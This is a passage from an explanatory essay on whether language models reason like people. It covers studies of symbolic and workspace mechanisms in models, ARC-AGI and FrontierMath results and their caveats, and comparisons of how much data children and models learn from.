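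Fodor and McLaughlin's older objection, that systematicity is optional in a network, also seems to apply, since a transformer passed the "jump" test after one kind of training and failed it after another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain why human thought is systematic by the network's design alone. It is less of a problem if people also have to learn to combine ideas, and Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to do so.

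Another experiment supports the comparison with people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network trained on many related tasks that could handle colour-animal combinations that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### Variables in a language model

Language models don't usually train on thousands of invented languages, but ordinary text may have a similar effect, because a story can give a character any name and a reader has to keep track of who is who. If it does, a language model might learn to handle items by their roles without special training.

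Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. They used the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each problem had two complete examples and a third with its last item missing, all made from randomly chosen tokens. The model completed 95 percent correctly. Given "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and "cup key", for instance, it should answer "cup". The researchers found three stages:

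1. In early layers, some attention heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on the position of the matching word, with little information about the word itself. For "cat dog cat", the result is something like "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, other heads use the results from the complete examples to predict that the missing word will also be "same as the first".
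3. In later layers, a further group of heads finds the first word of the unfinished example, "cup", and makes it the likely answer.

"Same as the first" works like a variable, because it can stand for "cat", "sun" or "cup".

To test this account, the researchers had to change a word's role without changing the word. In "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat", the last word is the same, but it matches the first word in one and the second in the other. They ran the model on ABA examples, but replaced the activations of the early heads at each final word with those from the matching ABB examples. The model shifted towards the answer that the ABB rule would give, which is "key" in the example above. Its answer should have stayed the same if the heads had passed on only the word itself.

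Switching off the most important heads of each kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Switching off less important heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until nearly all the heads were off. This is strong evidence that the model used these heads on this task. But each of these tests used only 20 problems, and the task is very simple. It depends on repetition, which people also find much easier than other patterns.

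The variables were also imperfect, because the activations kept some trace of the specific word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why content affects language models' reasoning, and that the human brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way. This would fit the everyday-reasoning experiments, where both the form and the content of a problem affected how people reasoned. However, nobody has found these mechanisms in people.

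*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a rule task also developed the early kind of head. So a network can learn something like variables, though Marcus thought engineers would have to build them in. The transformer's design may still help, because attention already compares items and keeps their keys separate from their values.

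### A shared workspace

The variables in Yang's experiment served one task. Flexible thinking also requires the same information to be available for many tasks. Someone who has France in mind can name its capital, say what language people speak there, or compare it with Spain. According to global workspace theory, one theory of how the brain does this, many specialized processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it.

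Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with internal representations that the model could readily put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

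J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is the list of activations in the layer being studied, and h_final is the corresponding list for the last layer. Multiplying h by J estimates its effect on the last layer. The researchers use this estimate to identify the words that the model is inclined to use, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general inclination from what comes next in any one text.

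When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words they read from its internal representations included "halfway" and "done". Neither word appeared in the instructions or the answer, so the model seemed to be tracking its progress internally. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

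This resembles Hinton's picture of a thin layer of deliberate reasoning on top of a great deal of automatic processing. Defenders of the language of thought emphasize a similar property, that a thought can take part in reasoning about any subject. But brain activity can circulate in loops, an important difference from a transformer, which goes through its layers once per pass, in one direction. The method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses part of any workspace.

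Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside scrutiny is important. It invited commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their criticism was useful, but it is no substitute for other groups repeating the experiments.

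Even if the finding holds up, a shared workspace could support rules and shortcuts equally well. A model could hold 36 and 59 in the workspace and still find their sum by combining an estimate with the last digit.

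## How AI systems do on problems unlike their training

Unfamiliar questions can help show whether an AI system has learned a general method or a collection of shortcuts, but they are hard to find for a language model trained on much of the internet. François Chollet, a software engineer who created a widely used neural network library, has been designing such questions since 2019. The scores on his tests are the best record of how AI systems handle problems unlike their training data.

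### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A score on a single task measures skill, and developers can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or writing enough of the program themselves. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it could not have learned draughts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill the output of that process.

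Leaving out some weights, his formula for a single task is:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Priors are the knowledge it had from the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. A system's intelligence is its average result over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems both start with 10 units of priors and reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 1, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 1,000. Their results are 1/20 and 1/1,010, so the first is about 50 times as intelligent by this measure. Nobody can calculate the real quantities, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest computer program for a job, and no general procedure can find that length. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to designing tests.

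Problems that test intelligence must be unfamiliar because a system that has practised a task thoroughly faces almost no generalization difficulty, so even a perfect score shows little intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it. A system could in principle reach human level while learning very inefficiently, but most jobs keep producing problems that nobody has prepared for.

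### Filling in the rooms

Chollet's test is called ARC, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge about objects, counting and simple geometry. In one puzzle from the public training set, the first pair looks like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

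```
before          after
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

In one puzzle made of before-and-after pairs of grids, a black square turns yellow if green shuts it in. This means that no path up, down, left or right leads from the square to the edge of the grid. In one pair, two black squares turn yellow, and each has green on all four sides, so that pair also fits a simpler rule that any black square with four green neighbours turns yellow. The simpler rule fails on later pairs with larger green outlines, where every square inside an outline turns yellow, including those with no green neighbours. If an outline has a gap, the squares inside it stay black. People tend to see the correct rule quickly, as filling in rooms.

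A solver that had learned only what small patches look like would probably use the four-neighbour rule. The right answer requires the idea of being inside something of any size or shape. A correct answer wouldn't show whether a network represents that idea as a rule or as a very abstract pattern. But if the puzzle is new, the network can't have recalled the answer.

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People can solve all of its puzzles without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition.

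### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version in which each game had 8 to 10 levels and each level added something new. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

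The paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes to solve a game on first meeting it. Every action gives the player some experience of the game, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less. Under the scoring rules at launch, the score for a completed level was roughly:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second most efficient first-time player. If that player took 10 actions, a model that took 20 scored 25 percent, and one that took 100 scored 1 percent. A low score could therefore mean that a model solved very few levels or that it took many extra actions to solve them. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent, so a model can score well below 100 percent and still beat the average tester.

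### From 3 percent to nearly full marks

The best systems solved about 3 percent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent in November.

Scores on the games rose even faster. In the table, "notes only" is ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward the notes it saves. "Full memory" uses the developer's own tools for managing a long conversation.

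| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Notes only | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes only | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Notes only | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes only | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Full memory | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in the spring. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 100 percent. ARC Prize lists results from both setups in one column, so these later scores should not be compared with the "notes only" rows.

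ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for puzzle skill. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who finished. In the full-memory setup, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected an efficiency gap to remain even after machines could finish the games.

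### What the surrounding software adds

To play a game, a language model needs other software, called a harness, to send it each screen, carry out the action it picks, and control how much of the past it sees on the next turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had been lowering its models' scores. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

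For Astra, memory mattered more than thinking time. With full memory and its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent, 34 points above its best result with notes only, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrected a comparison that it and many other outlets had made between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent, which came from different setups. The fair comparison is between GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent with notes only, which is still a very large gain in two months.

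Neither memory setting contains any information about the games. They help the model as paper helps someone adding long numbers, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play badly too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The notes-only result is still useful, because ARC Prize thinks an AI with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

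Marcus counts tools that run code as symbolic help. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third setup where it could write and run its own programs. In tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for combat and one for the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs form an explicit world model in symbolic form, much like what Marcus said AI needed.

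But Astra also used symbols without a code interpreter. Its notes for a game called s5i5 include the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms. Astra made up this notation itself for the games. The result supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols and models help with unfamiliar problems, but it counts against his view that engineers have to build them in. The notes don't show how the network came up with its plans, which could have been entirely through pattern matching.

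The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so Astra's results with its own programs cannot be fairly compared with theirs. People do use such tools at work, so it would be fairer to let both use them.

### Whether the problems were really new

ARC Prize keeps its test games off the public web, so a model is unlikely to have seen them before. But the type of game may still be familiar, because a developer can study the 25 public games, generate thousands like them, and train a model on those.

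Something similar happened with the original puzzles. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, but OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes. ARC Prize designed the games partly because training data aimed at the puzzles had made high scores harder to interpret. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that scores on the games would also rise fast if the big laboratories targeted them "like they did for ARC-2". (Readers quote his post in a Hacker News discussion that intenex began.)

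Under Chollet's formula, targeted practice adds to experience and reduces generalization difficulty, so the same score shows less intelligence. Outsiders can't tell how much less without knowing what the companies trained on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The results give this some support. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small model scored 81.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.6 percent on the games. The games are harder in several ways, so the gap doesn't prove targeted training, but it shows that success on one kind of unfamiliar problem may not carry over to another.

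Practice on similar games would not fully explain Astra's performance, because a model still has to find out how each new game works, and Astra did this in fewer actions than most people. It may have learned a general way to explore games, but such methods can be limited to a narrow range of problems. Lake and Baroni, for example, found that their training failed on longer sequences. It would therefore be useful to know how different a problem can be before Astra's method stops working.

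Some evidence comes from outside ARC. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel to one that people have written a great deal about.

People prepare too. The human testers had no special training, but most had presumably spent years with games, mazes, keys and doors. Students practise on old exam papers, and their results are still informative, though less so if the new paper is nearly the same as the old ones. People and models need different amounts of preparation, and the scores don't measure that difference.

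*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) cited neural networks' lasting difficulty with ARC puzzles as independent support for the claim that nothing in their design makes them systematic. Four months later, a model solved more than 90 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Networks might still need special training to become systematic, as Fodor and McLaughlin would have expected, but failure on these puzzles is no longer evidence that they do, whatever explains the scores.

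### What it costs

Chollet's main formula doesn't count money or computing power, but ARC Prize reports costs alongside scores because a system could solve puzzles by trying huge numbers of possibilities. The best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24 percent of ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 percent at $2.20. The company Poetiq reached 54 percent at about $30 with a system that had a model repeatedly check and improve its own answers. (The Claude and Poetiq figures come from ARC Prize's December 2025 analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.) *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this work, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

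Astra's 99.9 percent run on the games cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. The gap is much wider when Astra's cost is compared with the cost of the energy a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and ARC Prize estimates that this much electricity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

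A high cost matters to an employer choosing between a person and a machine, but it is less relevant to whether present methods can reach human level, since engineers are good at making a working method cheaper. Astra's 62.7 percent run cost $26,098. Its best run cost less, apparently because Astra did not have to keep working out the same things. Counting actions rules out the crudest kind of search, in which a player tries every action to see what happens. A model could still consider a vast number of possibilities before each move, and the action count would not include them.

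### Mathematics that nobody had done

Some problems in mathematics are new in a stronger sense, because no person knows the answer. FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, is a step toward such problems. Mathematicians wrote its problems and kept most of them unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5 percent when Epoch released it in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent, and the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch now considers the tier too easy to be useful for comparing models.

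The two figures are for slightly different tests. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The checking program compares only final answers, so a model can get credit for a guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right answer. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held some back. Somebody had already solved every problem in the set, since checking requires a known answer.

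The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them still open. Epoch has a test made of such open problems, and Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, according to MindStudio, which sells AI software. That is far below the 98 percent, but people have failed to solve these problems for decades, and most professional mathematicians would score zero.

Claims that AI has solved Erdős problems need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

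A better case came in January 2026 with problem 728, which Nat Sothanaphan described in a write-up as the first that people regard as solved by AI on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof depends on a theorem that Ernst Kummer published in 1852. It implies that the number of times a prime p divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, there are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6. In base 2, the number 3 is written 11, and adding 11 to 11 takes two carries, so 2 divides 20 exactly twice (20 = 2 × 2 × 5). The proof shows that some values of m produce enough carries for many primes at once.

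Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what people meant to ask. Erdős had worded this problem loosely, so people had to agree on a sensible reading before they could accept the answer.

OpenAI has since made much larger claims. It says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s. The conjecture says that if removing any one connection leaves a network in one piece, some set of loops uses every connection exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many come with computer-checkable Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to judge how many of the 722 matter.

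Sceptics can say that even correct results only recombine known methods. That is roughly true of problem 728, but it is also true of most human mathematics. Sothanaphan writes that the argument resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. Kummer's theorem had been known for more than 150 years, and the new part was seeing that it could settle this question, a step Hofstadter would call an analogy.

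A more demanding standard would be to introduce a concept that changes which questions mathematicians ask. One reader in the Hacker News discussion said that AI had found counterexamples and proved theorems but had not, as far as they knew, produced anything like a new definition. If so, that limits what AI can add to science. It is weaker evidence that AI falls below human level, because few mathematicians ever introduce an important concept. This limit could matter more if researchers rely on AI systems to find the ideas that AI still lacks.

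### What the sceptics say now

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on it as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Knoop said, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they don't reproduce the complexity of the real world.

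Chollet has had to revise his forecast. In 2024 he doubted that language models and scaling alone could crack ARC, as *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* recounts. His abstract for a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". When the games came out, he expected a leading model to master them in about a year. After Astra he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast, and that the new models would challenge views people had formed from earlier ones, according to the post that readers quote in the Hacker News discussion. (His remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by years is from 2024. It circulated again in October 2026, but it isn't a response to these scores.)

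In 2025, Chollet argued that the field was moving away from simply making models bigger and towards systems that adapt to new problems, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports. He may have been partly right, since Astra adapts during a game and its developers did more than enlarge an older model. Whether their additions are new ideas or refinements is a separate dispute.

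When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replied that Marcus had helped to write a definition and then switched to ten requirements taken from a bet, several of them closer to superhuman ability. Marcus is right about Huang's announcement, but a sceptic also needs a standard that doesn't change as systems improve.

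Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspect that companies rerun tests under slightly different conditions until they get the best score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement listed Astra's score on the games as 98.6 percent, while the final version listed 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's results include both scores, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may just have switched to the higher one. The switch made little difference, since the lowest of the six full-memory scores was 96.7 percent.

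Results on other tasks are a stronger reason to doubt that the game scores show general ability. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that after Astra scored 100 percent on the games, users complained that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops. It also did no better than its predecessor on an independent index of programming ability. User complaints alone are weak evidence, but a large gain in the general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks should have improved its results on more of these tasks.

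Developers may have trained their models on similar games, or the games may be easier to learn from than a job because they respond to every action at once and always have a definite way to win. Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing models on new kinds of task without announcing the format in advance. Some tasks could give clear feedback after every action, and others none until the end.

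## How much experience people and machines need to learn

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn ARC Prize's games, but that comparison leaves out earlier experience. Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A learner has high sample efficiency if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. Many critics of current AI think people are so much more sample-efficient that brains must learn in some better way.

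### Counting words

Frank (2023) put a soft upper limit of about a million words a month on the language a child hears, which adds up to 60 million by age five. The usual estimate for early adolescence is about 100 million, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million by age 13.

Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, though many keep the exact number secret. LeCun takes 20 trillion as typical. At about 1.3 tokens to a word, that is roughly 15 trillion words, which gives this ratio:

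15 trillion / 100 million = 150,000

If the child heard 200 million words, the ratio falls to about 75,000, and if she heard 50 million, it rises to 300,000.

The ratio was much smaller a few years ago. GPT-3, which came out in 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens according to Frank, only about 4,000 times a child's 100 million words. The gap has grown because developers use more text, so it doesn't measure how much text a network needs for any particular skill. Much of the extra text also teaches models about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old knows. A fair comparison would be to train a network on as many words as a child gets and test what it learns.

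### Networks with a child's share of text

Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or at most 100 million words. A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years. The text includes transcribed conversations with children, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles.

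One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences like "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people choose the expected sentence about 89 percent of the time. In 2024 the winning network, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel's GPT-BERT, scored about 86 percent after training on 100 million words.

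That result changes how to interpret the word counts. *Reading Without a Reader* tested two small models from the Pythia family, and the better one reached 80.5 percent on BLiMP after about 230 billion words. The paper concludes that the machine needs a thousand to ten thousand times as much language as a child. But Pythia's developers had fixed the amount of training text in advance, and a network designed to learn from less text did better with less than a thousandth as much. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that networks trained on child-sized amounts of text even beat Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens, in the first challenge's evaluation.

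A child learns more than grammar from 100 million words. EWoK tests basic knowledge about objects, places and people, and GPT-BERT scored about 58 percent on it, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Children are far better at knowing what happens when someone drops a cup, presumably because they have done it themselves. The second challenge let entrants train on images as well as text, but no entry that used images beat the organizers' baseline models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) calls using visual information while learning language a significant challenge for current designs.

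The comparison with children is also only rough. The rules described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) let a network go through its text ten times, so it can practice on a billion words in total from a text of 100 million. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 percent of the first challenge's text suited a child's experience, and that the organizers later raised the share of child-oriented text to 70 percent. On the other hand, children can ask questions and see what people are talking about, which the networks could not do.

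Recent improvements have come from changes to familiar networks. Among models trained on 10 million words in the 2025 challenge, the one that did best on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, with the choice of which words to hide adjusted during training. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) made a transformer's memory of exact words fade as people's does. The transformer learned language better but became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. These refinements suggest that learning English grammar from about as many words as a child hears does not require a new kind of learner. Most of this work is on English, and a Chinese version of the challenge began only in 2026.

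### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained a network on recordings from one child, who wore a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of the child's waking life, with transcripts of what adults said.

The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made a frame's list and an utterance's list more alike if the two came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. This is association by closeness in time, much as Hume described it. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" gradually comes to resemble the lists for frames that show a ball.

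The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings and asked it to pick the matching frame. It was right about 62 percent of the time over 22 words, where guessing would get 25 percent. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images, got about 67 percent on the same test. The first network was right only about 35 percent of the time when the pictures showed single objects on a white background, many of them quite different from the child's toys.

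So a network with no built-in knowledge of objects or words can learn what some nouns refer to from a small sample of one child's life. But the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which a baby has to do for herself. A typical two-year-old says a few hundred words and has begun to combine them, neither of which the experiment tested.

### Counting bytes

LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In an interview quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he compared the text a model reads with what a child sees by the age of four:

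- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes
- Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

He rounds both to about 100 terabytes, since some models train on 30 trillion tokens. He made the same comparison on stage in Paris in 2026, as The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

These numbers are rough. In March 2024, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second and that a model is trained on 20 terabytes of text. By those figures, the child had over 50 times as much data as the model. The later figures reduce that ratio to about two, mostly because LeCun cut his estimate for the optic nerve to a tenth of the earlier one.

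Even so, the calculation shows that counting only words greatly underestimates children's experience of the world, because they have also watched it for thousands of hours. But it weakens another of LeCun's arguments, that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. If every byte from the eyes counts, a four-year-old has had about as much data as a language model, and AI might need more video rather than a more efficient way of learning. LeCun answers that existing methods can't learn well from video because they waste effort predicting details that nobody could predict.

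Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A camera recording a white wall at 2 megabytes a second produces about 170 gigabytes a day, hundreds of times the full text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but a learner would gain almost nothing from the footage. They would gain even less from a long list of coin tosses, which can't be compressed at all. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant, but he considers this an advantage, because a learner can only discover regularities in data that contain them. That seems right, but it means we need to measure how much of the data helps with the tasks at hand, and nobody knows how to do that for a child.

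Other ways of counting give very different answers. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates that children aged four to six move their gaze to a new point about 2.6 times a second. At that rate, 16,000 waking hours contain about 150 million glances, close to the 142 million images Meta used to train its vision network DINOv2 in 2023. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that human behaviour draws on only about 10 bits of information a second, however much reaches the senses. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

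Blind children are a more direct problem for the argument from vision, because they receive none of those 115 terabytes yet learn to talk and reason. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl, blind almost from birth, who used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands and understood that sighted people could see things from a distance. Her case shows that a child can learn without most of the bytes in LeCun's calculation, but it doesn't show that text would be enough, because touch and hearing also carry a great deal of data.

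### What evolution could have passed on

Another reply to the word count is that evolution did the pretraining, much as Amodei suggested. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind its own species digs. No learning method could explain these abilities, because the animals have had little or no relevant experience.

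Zador therefore thinks people are wrong to compare training an artificial network with childhood alone, because training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be just as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, the data that shaped a baby's brain would include the lives of all its ancestors.

But whatever evolution has built into the brain has to be encoded in the genome, which can hold only about 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with the information needed for a full wiring diagram of the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection goes means identifying one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits. Specifying all the connections would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's total capacity.

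A very simple animal's genome would be big enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a complete list would fit in about 7 kilobytes. A human genome can contain only rules for growing the connections, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which would wire up a grid of any size.

The genome's small capacity limits how far evolution can explain the gap. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times what the genome can hold. When engineers train a model further for a new purpose, they start with all its weights. A baby inherits far less information and, as Sutskever pointed out, nothing specific to skills as recent as programming.

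Evolution could have passed on good starting points and good ways of choosing what to learn from. For example, babies turn towards faces and voices from the start, and they look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, 2026). In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that eight-month-olds in high chairs throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and are then fascinated by a helium balloon, which doesn't fall. Unlike a language model, which learns from whatever its developers collected, a baby picks many of her own experiments.

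If this is what evolution supplied, babies learn quickly because they inherited a better way to learn, which is what the critics say AI lacks. That weakens the reply that "evolution did the pretraining." Engineers could still make up for that lack with more data, as Amodei expects, at least where the data exist.

The genome's size doesn't show that the brain's learning method is simple, since a complicated one would still fit. Similarities across brain areas and species are better evidence. Zador points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, and that nobody has found a principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks. He and his colleagues later trained small networks to generate the connections of larger ones, as a genome does for a brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* concludes that this compression favours simple circuits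 that a brain can reuse and adapt. If the same circuits serve mice and people, much of the difference between them may come from size and culture. That would encourage people who believe in scaling, but it wouldn't show whether transformers already do what those circuits do.

Zador himself concluded that only a machine built much like a brain could do what people do. In 2019 he thought networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become fluent without any of the inherited structure he described, so he was wrong, at least about language.

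Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, drew a similar lesson in a debate with LeCun. According to 林's article *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, on a Taiwanese financial news site, Brown cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as proof that a slow learner can still surpass people. AlphaGo's successors played millions of games against themselves, far more than any person could. This is a counterexample to the claim that inefficient learners can't reach human level, but it doesn't show that they can do so in jobs where nobody can practise a million times.

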